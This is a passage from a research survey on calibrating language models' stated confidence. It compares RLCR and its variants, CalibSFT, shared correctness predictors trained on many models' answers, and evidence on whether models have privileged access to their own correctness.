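Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better than a classifier partly because the model's confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve. If so, a separate predictor might benefit in the same way from learning on answers produced throughout training. The predictor in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* learned this way, and its advantage over RL methods grew when it moved from mathematics to factual questions. The classifiers in the table learned only from the RLVR model's answers, so their poor transfer may be weak evidence about separate predictors in general.

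### A larger margin for correct answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, argue that RLCR should reward correct answers by a wider margin. They trained agents to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, using a fixed mixture of Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. Their margin-separated reward is

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer
- −β₂q² for an incorrect answer.

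With positive β₁ and β₂, a correct answer earns at least 1 and an incorrect one at most 0. This reward was compared with RLCR and a version of RLCR that multiplies the Brier penalty by one-third. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 factual questions, was not in the training data.

| Reward | NQ: accuracy | NQ: ECE | NQ: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
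|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration reward | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.563 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 0.693 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| One-third Brier penalty | 67.7% | 0.281 | 0.629 | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
| Margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.238 | 0.637 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

RLCR transferred best to SimpleQA by ECE and AUROC, but it also answered 40% fewer questions correctly than the agent with no calibration reward. Wrong answers with a confidence near 0 are easy to rank and perfectly calibrated, so an agent can improve both measures by giving up. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR nearly halved accuracy even on NQ, from 43.1% to 22.3%. In theory, RLCR never favors a wrong answer, but its incentive to attempt hard questions may be too weak for an agent that also has to learn to search.

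The margin-separated reward improved ranking and calibration without this loss, but it is less novel than it looks. When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, it is simply (1 + β) times an RLCR reward whose Brier penalty has the weight β/(1 + β). GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so the constant factor hardly matters. With β = 1/2, the reward is effectively the one-third version. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the best report is no longer p but

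β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)].

With β₂ twice as large as β₁, for example, the model should report 54% for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

SimpleQA is a fairly mild shift because it has short factual questions like those in NQ, and the agents searched the same copy of Wikipedia. Calibration also improved over the ordinary search agent when Xuan and colleagues switched to live web search. For mathematics, they trained a new agent that could run code, and its ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.151 to 0.057. This result shows the reward works in another domain, but it doesn't test whether confidence learned in search transfers to mathematics.

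That transfer could be difficult because the two tools affected confidence in opposite ways. Before adding any calibration reward, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools to versions trained with RL to use them. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.879 to 0.948 with search on NQ, but fell from 0.971 to 0.890 with code on MATH-500.

### Confidence levels the model rarely states

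RL can reward only the confidence values a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from three open models before RL. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

The paper shows that in a simple model of learning, the push towards each confidence level is

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

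Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. But the expected gradient towards stating 0.3 is only 0.0036, compared with 0.09 if the model stated both levels equally often. With eight responses per question, 92% of questions would have no response stating 0.3.

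After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. CalibSFT is meant to correct this by fine-tuning the model on a full range of confidence levels before RL. The target for each response is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own label (1 if correct, 0 if not). If 20 of 50 answers to a question are correct, the target is 0.7 for the correct answers and 0.2 for the others. CalibSFT then samples equal numbers of responses for each target level, which avoids the shortage of low targets in Cacioli's filtered set.

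The table gives averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight new datasets, which cover trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | New datasets: AUROC | New datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

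CalibSFT alone improved calibration on new datasets but made ranking worse. Adding it before RLCR cut ECE on new datasets by 0.13 and raised AUROC by only 0.02. The researchers repeated the comparison with four other calibration rewards. Across all five rewards, adding CalibSFT first raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 on mathematics and 0.03 on new datasets.

The paper also reports that AUROC stayed flat during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0.719 to 0.824 in the table. A possible explanation is that the two results were measured on different questions.

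Confidence also settled on a few values in other studies. In *CALIBER* (2026), confidence stated before reasoning collapsed to a few levels early in training and did not recover unless the researchers trained confidence first. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a Qwen model trained with a Brier-type reward reached a very low ECE using a small set of mostly low confidence values, while a Llama model used a wider range.

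### Better calibration without better ranking

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state two confidence levels, one for its reasoning (r) and one for its answer (q). Their reward is RLCR's minus λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is correct, or minus λ₂r² if it is wrong. They aim to make the model confident in an answer only when it is also confident in its reasoning.

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on six new datasets with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both methods. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.17 versus 0.22) and a higher AUROC (0.69 versus 0.66).

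The lower ECE may come partly from a bias towards low confidence. The penalty on wrong answers lowers r, and the penalty on correct answers then pulls q towards r. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct is 0.58. Underreporting confidence helps on new domains if the model is overconfident there, but would hurt where it is already well calibrated.

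Lee and Lee's RLCR runs are also a check on the original results. The table shows how RLCR changed confidence on new datasets in three studies.

| Study | Trained on | Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.28 |
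| Lee and Lee | HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.28 | 0.30 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.31 |

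Calibration improved substantially in every run, but AUROC rose by at most 0.04 in the later runs. The test datasets differ between studies, so the comparison is rough. In six of the seven runs, always stating 50% would have given a better Brier score than RLCR did.

Much of the transfer therefore seems to be a general drop in confidence. This makes the model's confidence scores less misleading but does little to help a user decide which answers to accept, so *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards mainly by how many answers a user could accept at a given error rate.

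### One training domain or several

No published study seems to compare training on one domain with training on several under the same calibration reward. Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and mathematics separately, as did Lee and Lee. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained on either mathematics or code, and *CalibraRL* (2026) tested transfer with a separate model for each of three question-answering datasets. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on two datasets, but always in the same mixture. Lee and Lee expect more varied training data to help and list its absence as a limitation.

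The choice of training domain matters. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), RL on HotpotQA improved results on MedCaseReasoning, a medical dataset, but training on the medical data didn't help with HotpotQA. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) studied single and combined domains for ordinary RL, and found that training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but could harm coding. Its results cover task performance, so they don't show how mixing domains would affect confidence. Yang and colleagues found that training probes on a mixture gave no reliable benefit on unrelated exam questions.

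A fair test would train three models on 15,000 questions each (one on HotpotQA, one on Big-Math and one on an equal mixture of both) and compare them on code and medicine.

A model trained on the mixture could still use the domain shortcut. Balancing correct and incorrect answers in advance wouldn't remove the shortcut for long, because RL changes how often the model is right. During RLCR training, for example, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 62.1%. The weights for correct and incorrect answers would need regular updates and should apply only to the confidence penalty, so that they don't change the incentive to answer correctly.

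## Training one predictor on the answers of many language models

The language models in the last two sections mostly learned to judge their own answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained one predictor to judge the answers of eight models.

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed described an earlier form of the idea, the assessor, in 2022. An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates, from the question alone, whether a particular AI system will answer it correctly.

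### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-8B with low-rank adapters as their predictor. The prompt contains the answering model's name, the question and the full answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The output is the probability of "yes".

The graded answers came from eight models. Five were Qwen models (Qwen3-8B itself and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters), and the other three were Gemma3-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 70B. All eight answered the same MMLU questions in free text, and a model judge graded their responses against the reference answers.

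For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned eight single-model predictors, also starting from Qwen3-8B, on about 10,000 graded answers each. The shared predictor trained on all eight sets, about 80,000 answers, for as many steps as the eight single-model predictors combined, so the two approaches took about the same amount of compute. But the shared predictor trained on eight times as many answers as any single-model predictor.

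They repeated the comparison on TriviaQA and on Spider, where models must turn questions into database queries. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that the predictor classified correctly.

| Answers judged | Accuracy, single-model | Accuracy, shared | AUROC, single-model | AUROC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of eight models | 80.7% | 82.9% | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| MMLU, Gemma3-27B | 79.8% | 83.6% | 0.811 | 0.865 |
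| MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 84.9% | 0.776 | 0.840 |
| TriviaQA, average of eight models | 84.4% | 86.5% | 0.869 | 0.901 |
| Spider, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 80.5% | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3% | 89.8% | 0.901 | 0.929 |

On MMLU, accuracy rose by an average of 2.22 points and AUROC by an average of 0.041, and AUROC rose for all eight models. Calibration hardly changed because the single-model predictors were already well calibrated (their ECE averaged 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the shared predictor).

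Answers from several models probably help because they give more information about each question. Suppose six models choose option B, which is right, and two choose D. The training data for a single-model predictor includes only one of these answers and its label. The shared predictor's data includes all eight, which show that most of the models can answer the question and that B is right and D is wrong. Because the same question appears with both correct and incorrect labels, the shared predictor can't fit them just by recognizing a familiar question, which is the shortcut that *Inside-Out* warns about.

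But some of the gain came from longer training. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until their results on validation data stopped improving. The single-model predictor's AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894, slightly above the shared predictor's 0.890 in the main comparison. The shared predictor reached 0.912, so its advantage shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The remaining advantage could come from the variety of models or from the larger number of graded answers. Training a predictor on 80,000 answers from Llama alone would help separate these two effects.

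Developers who can't fine-tune a predictor can put graded answers in its prompt instead. The researchers tried this with the answering model's graded answers to the five past questions most similar to the new one. For Gemma's MMLU answers, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's stated confidence from 0.725 to 0.796, still well below the 0.865 of the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter predictor. The method didn't help Qwen3-8B, and each judgement took about 20 times as long as the fine-tuned predictor's.

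### What the other models' answers teach

To find out what the predictor relies on, the researchers removed parts of its input and retrained it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU:

| The predictor sees | Single-model | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

The shared version gains most (0.046) in the last row, which is an assessor. Much of what a predictor learns about one model from another model's record therefore seems to be which questions are hard.

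Xiao and colleagues put more weight on the predictor's ability to check an answer against its own knowledge. Seeing the answer letter raised the shared predictor's accuracy by about 7 points and the single-model predictor's by 4, which they take as a sign that this ability transfers well between models. However, the AUROC gains were similar, at 0.071 for the shared predictor and 0.075 for the single-model one.

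Removing the answering model's name had surprisingly little effect on the shared predictor that is given only the letter. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 and its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The name probably indicates how strong the answering model is, which helps set how many answers the predictor accepts but does little to identify which ones are right.

### A new model and a new dataset

A predictor that hardly needs a model's name should also work on models it has never seen. The researchers tested this on MMLU answers from two models outside the training set. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the shared predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, higher than the 0.853 of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, the shared predictor and the one trained on the model's own answers had nearly equal AUROCs (0.877 and 0.876), but the shared predictor's ECE was slightly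 higher (0.029 against 0.022). These results are encouraging, but the test was small, and only Phi-3-mini comes from a model family absent from the training set.

Transfer to a new dataset was less successful. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.839 | 0.155 | 82.7% |
| Shared, trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 | 82.8% |
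| The same, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 | 84.4% |
| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 | 84.4% |
| Shared, trained on TriviaQA | 0.905 | 0.029 | 84.7% |
| Shared, trained on both | 0.910 | 0.046 | 84.9% |

The MMLU predictor's ranking of answers transferred almost completely to TriviaQA, but its ECE was more than four times that of the single-model predictor trained on TriviaQA. A curve fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA answers corrected most of this calibration error and raised accuracy to the single-model predictor's level. A developer would have to fit a new curve for each new dataset.

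The good ranking may also depend on the choice of datasets. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, and the predictor's input included each answer, which it could check against facts it had learned. Moving from MMLU to database queries, or predicting TriviaQA results from the question alone, would be a harder test.

Adding more answering models can't make up for a lack of varied questions. If eight models each answer the same 10,000 questions, they produce 80,000 graded answers, but all in the same format, about the same subjects and under the same grading rule. If the questions include no trivia, those answers don't show how often a trivia answer that the predictor scores at 0.8 is correct.

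In the toy model of pooling, suppose that each answering model adds its own part to the difference between correct and incorrect answers, as large as the domain's part and at right angles to everything else. A probe trained on one model's answers in one domain then has a cosine of 0.33 with the shared direction. Adding seven more models in the same domain raises this to 0.43, but adding more models can't raise it past 0.45, because the domain's part is the same for all of them and doesn't average out. Eight models answering questions from eight domains would give 0.71.

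The predictor in the last row of the table, which was trained on both datasets, is a small step in that direction. It gave the best ranking on each dataset, but its probabilities for Llama's TriviaQA answers were less accurate. Both test datasets were in the training data, so it is unknown whether this predictor would do better on a third.

### Does a model know more about itself?

The shared predictor works only if an outsider can judge a model's answers about as well as the model itself can. Some researchers think a model should have an advantage over outsiders, which they call privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines a model as having privileged access if it can report on its internal state better than another model with the same external information.

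Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict both their own correctness and each other's, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. When the predictors were given the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers much better than Llama did (0.875 against 0.788). The researchers attributed this to Qwen's greater knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues had run a similar test in 2022 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, trained each to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA, and compared their predictions on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model gave higher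 scores to the questions that only it got right, but only by about 0.06.

They also trained each model on the other's record. A stronger model may predict everything better, and one model may be easier to predict than another. Both effects cancel when we subtract the average of the two cross-predictions from the average of the two self-predictions. The table shows this difference for both studies.

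| Pair of models | Input | Self-prediction AUROC | Cross-prediction AUROC | Advantage of self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two 12B models of 2022 | Question | 0.863, 0.872 | 0.846, 0.863 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.763, 0.747 | 0.732, 0.753 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | 0.730, 0.728 | 0.737, 0.703 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.838, 0.788 | 0.784, 0.875 | −0.02 |
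| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 0.791, 0.775 | 0.790, 0.804 | −0.01 |

On questions alone, the two studies found nearly the same advantage, about 0.01, although Kadavath and colleagues called their results mixed but encouraging and Xiao and colleagues saw little or no self-knowledge. An advantage that small could be noise, and it would hardly matter to a user even if it were real.

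When the predictor can see the answer, a model's advantage at predicting its own correctness becomes slightly negative. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat the error when it checks its own answer, while another model may detect it. Without any training as a correctness predictor, Qwen3-8B had AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.844 on the answers of four other models and 0.794 on its own.

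### Questions on which models disagree

The advantage may look small because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On those questions, a predictor that has learned when Gemma succeeds will usually be right about Llama too.

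Researchers trained linear probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether its answer would be correct. The probes used either the model's own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. On full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they still gave no advantage in mathematics.

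This difference makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem. The advantage appeared only from the early-to-middle layers onwards and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

However, the effect is small. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The paper's percentages imply that the probes' AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.5 to 0.6, even with a model's own hidden states. The researchers expected low scores because models tend to disagree on borderline questions.

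The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because one model succeeds and the other fails on each of these questions. If the probe partly tracks whether its own model will succeed, that signal will lead it to the wrong answer here. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but the gap probably overstates how much a model's own hidden states add.

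### Predicting behavior instead of correctness

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models predict their own behavior. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

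Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second character of its response by working out the response internally and then reading off that character. This method wouldn't tell the model whether the response is correct. A model that would answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France can find the second letter without knowing that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues similarly note that correctness depends on a truth the model can't directly access. A model could therefore have a large advantage in predicting its own behavior but almost none in predicting whether its answers are correct.

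Even for behavior, a model doesn't always predict itself better than another model does. The advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them (74.5% for Llama predicting itself, 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama), and models couldn't predict features of long responses such as stories.

Later work disagrees about how far the advantage extends:

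- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in two models' training data could produce the same result without introspection.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behavior helped others predict that behavior more than explanations from models in other families did, even stronger ones.

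### Hidden states and question text

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes seem to contradict the finding that models know little about their own correctness. The text-only classifiers in their study are assessors built on OpenAI's text embeddings, which represent a question as 3,072 numbers. After training on TriviaQA, the average AUROCs over all six models were:

| Test dataset | Assessor | Probe |
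|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor was better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. On the next four datasets, the probe was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain information about a model's own abilities that the question text lacks.

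The probe's clear advantage on new datasets may come from how well hidden states represent difficulty, rather than from self-knowledge. A language model's hidden states may represent difficulty better than a text embedding does, and in a form that any similar model would share. Ji and colleagues' results support this explanation, since Mistral's hidden states predicted Llama's hallucinations almost as well as Llama's own did.

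The text-based and hidden-state results come from different comparisons. Xiao and colleagues compared one language model with another and found that it hardly matters which of them reads the question. Their question-only predictors also compute hidden states, so they have access to much more than the wording. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a language model with a text embedding and found that the language model's signal transfers better. Both findings can be true if language models share most of the transferable signal.

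Researchers could train one probe on Mistral's hidden states and another on Llama's, both to predict Mistral's success on TriviaQA, and then test them on questions about cities and birth years. If the two did equally well, the signal that transfers would be general difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues compared such probes within datasets, but the comparison across datasets is missing.

### Sharing predictors that need hidden states

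A text-based predictor can judge any model's answers, but a probe's weights don't carry over from one model to another, because the numbers in different models' hidden states don't correspond. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 when they read another model's own hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* deals with a different problem, since the same outside model reads the questions in both training and testing.

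Their solution uses relations between hidden states, such as the distance between the states of two tokens, which should be easier to compare across models than the states' raw values. Simple features built from these distances raised AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. That is about the same as perplexity (0.63) and well below semantic entropy (0.75), neither of which needs training.

The full method also compares layers and groups of features, and trains on several models at once. During training, it repeatedly holds out one of these models to simulate transfer to an unfamiliar one. The researchers tested it on eight models, leaving out a whole family at a time (Llama, Ministral or Qwen), and report that it beat the other detectors. This is a stricter test of transfer between models than Xiao and colleagues' two held-out models, and text-based predictors should be tested this way too.

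A second model can also check an answer without any graded data. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has the second model read the answer and measures how unexpected it finds each token. If the second model gives an answer's T tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to an answer's three tokens, the answer scores 1.16. If the last probability is 0.1 instead, the score rises to 2.40, which suggests that the models disagree. The check takes only one pass through the second model. However, a wrong answer will get a low score when both models have learned the same falsehood.
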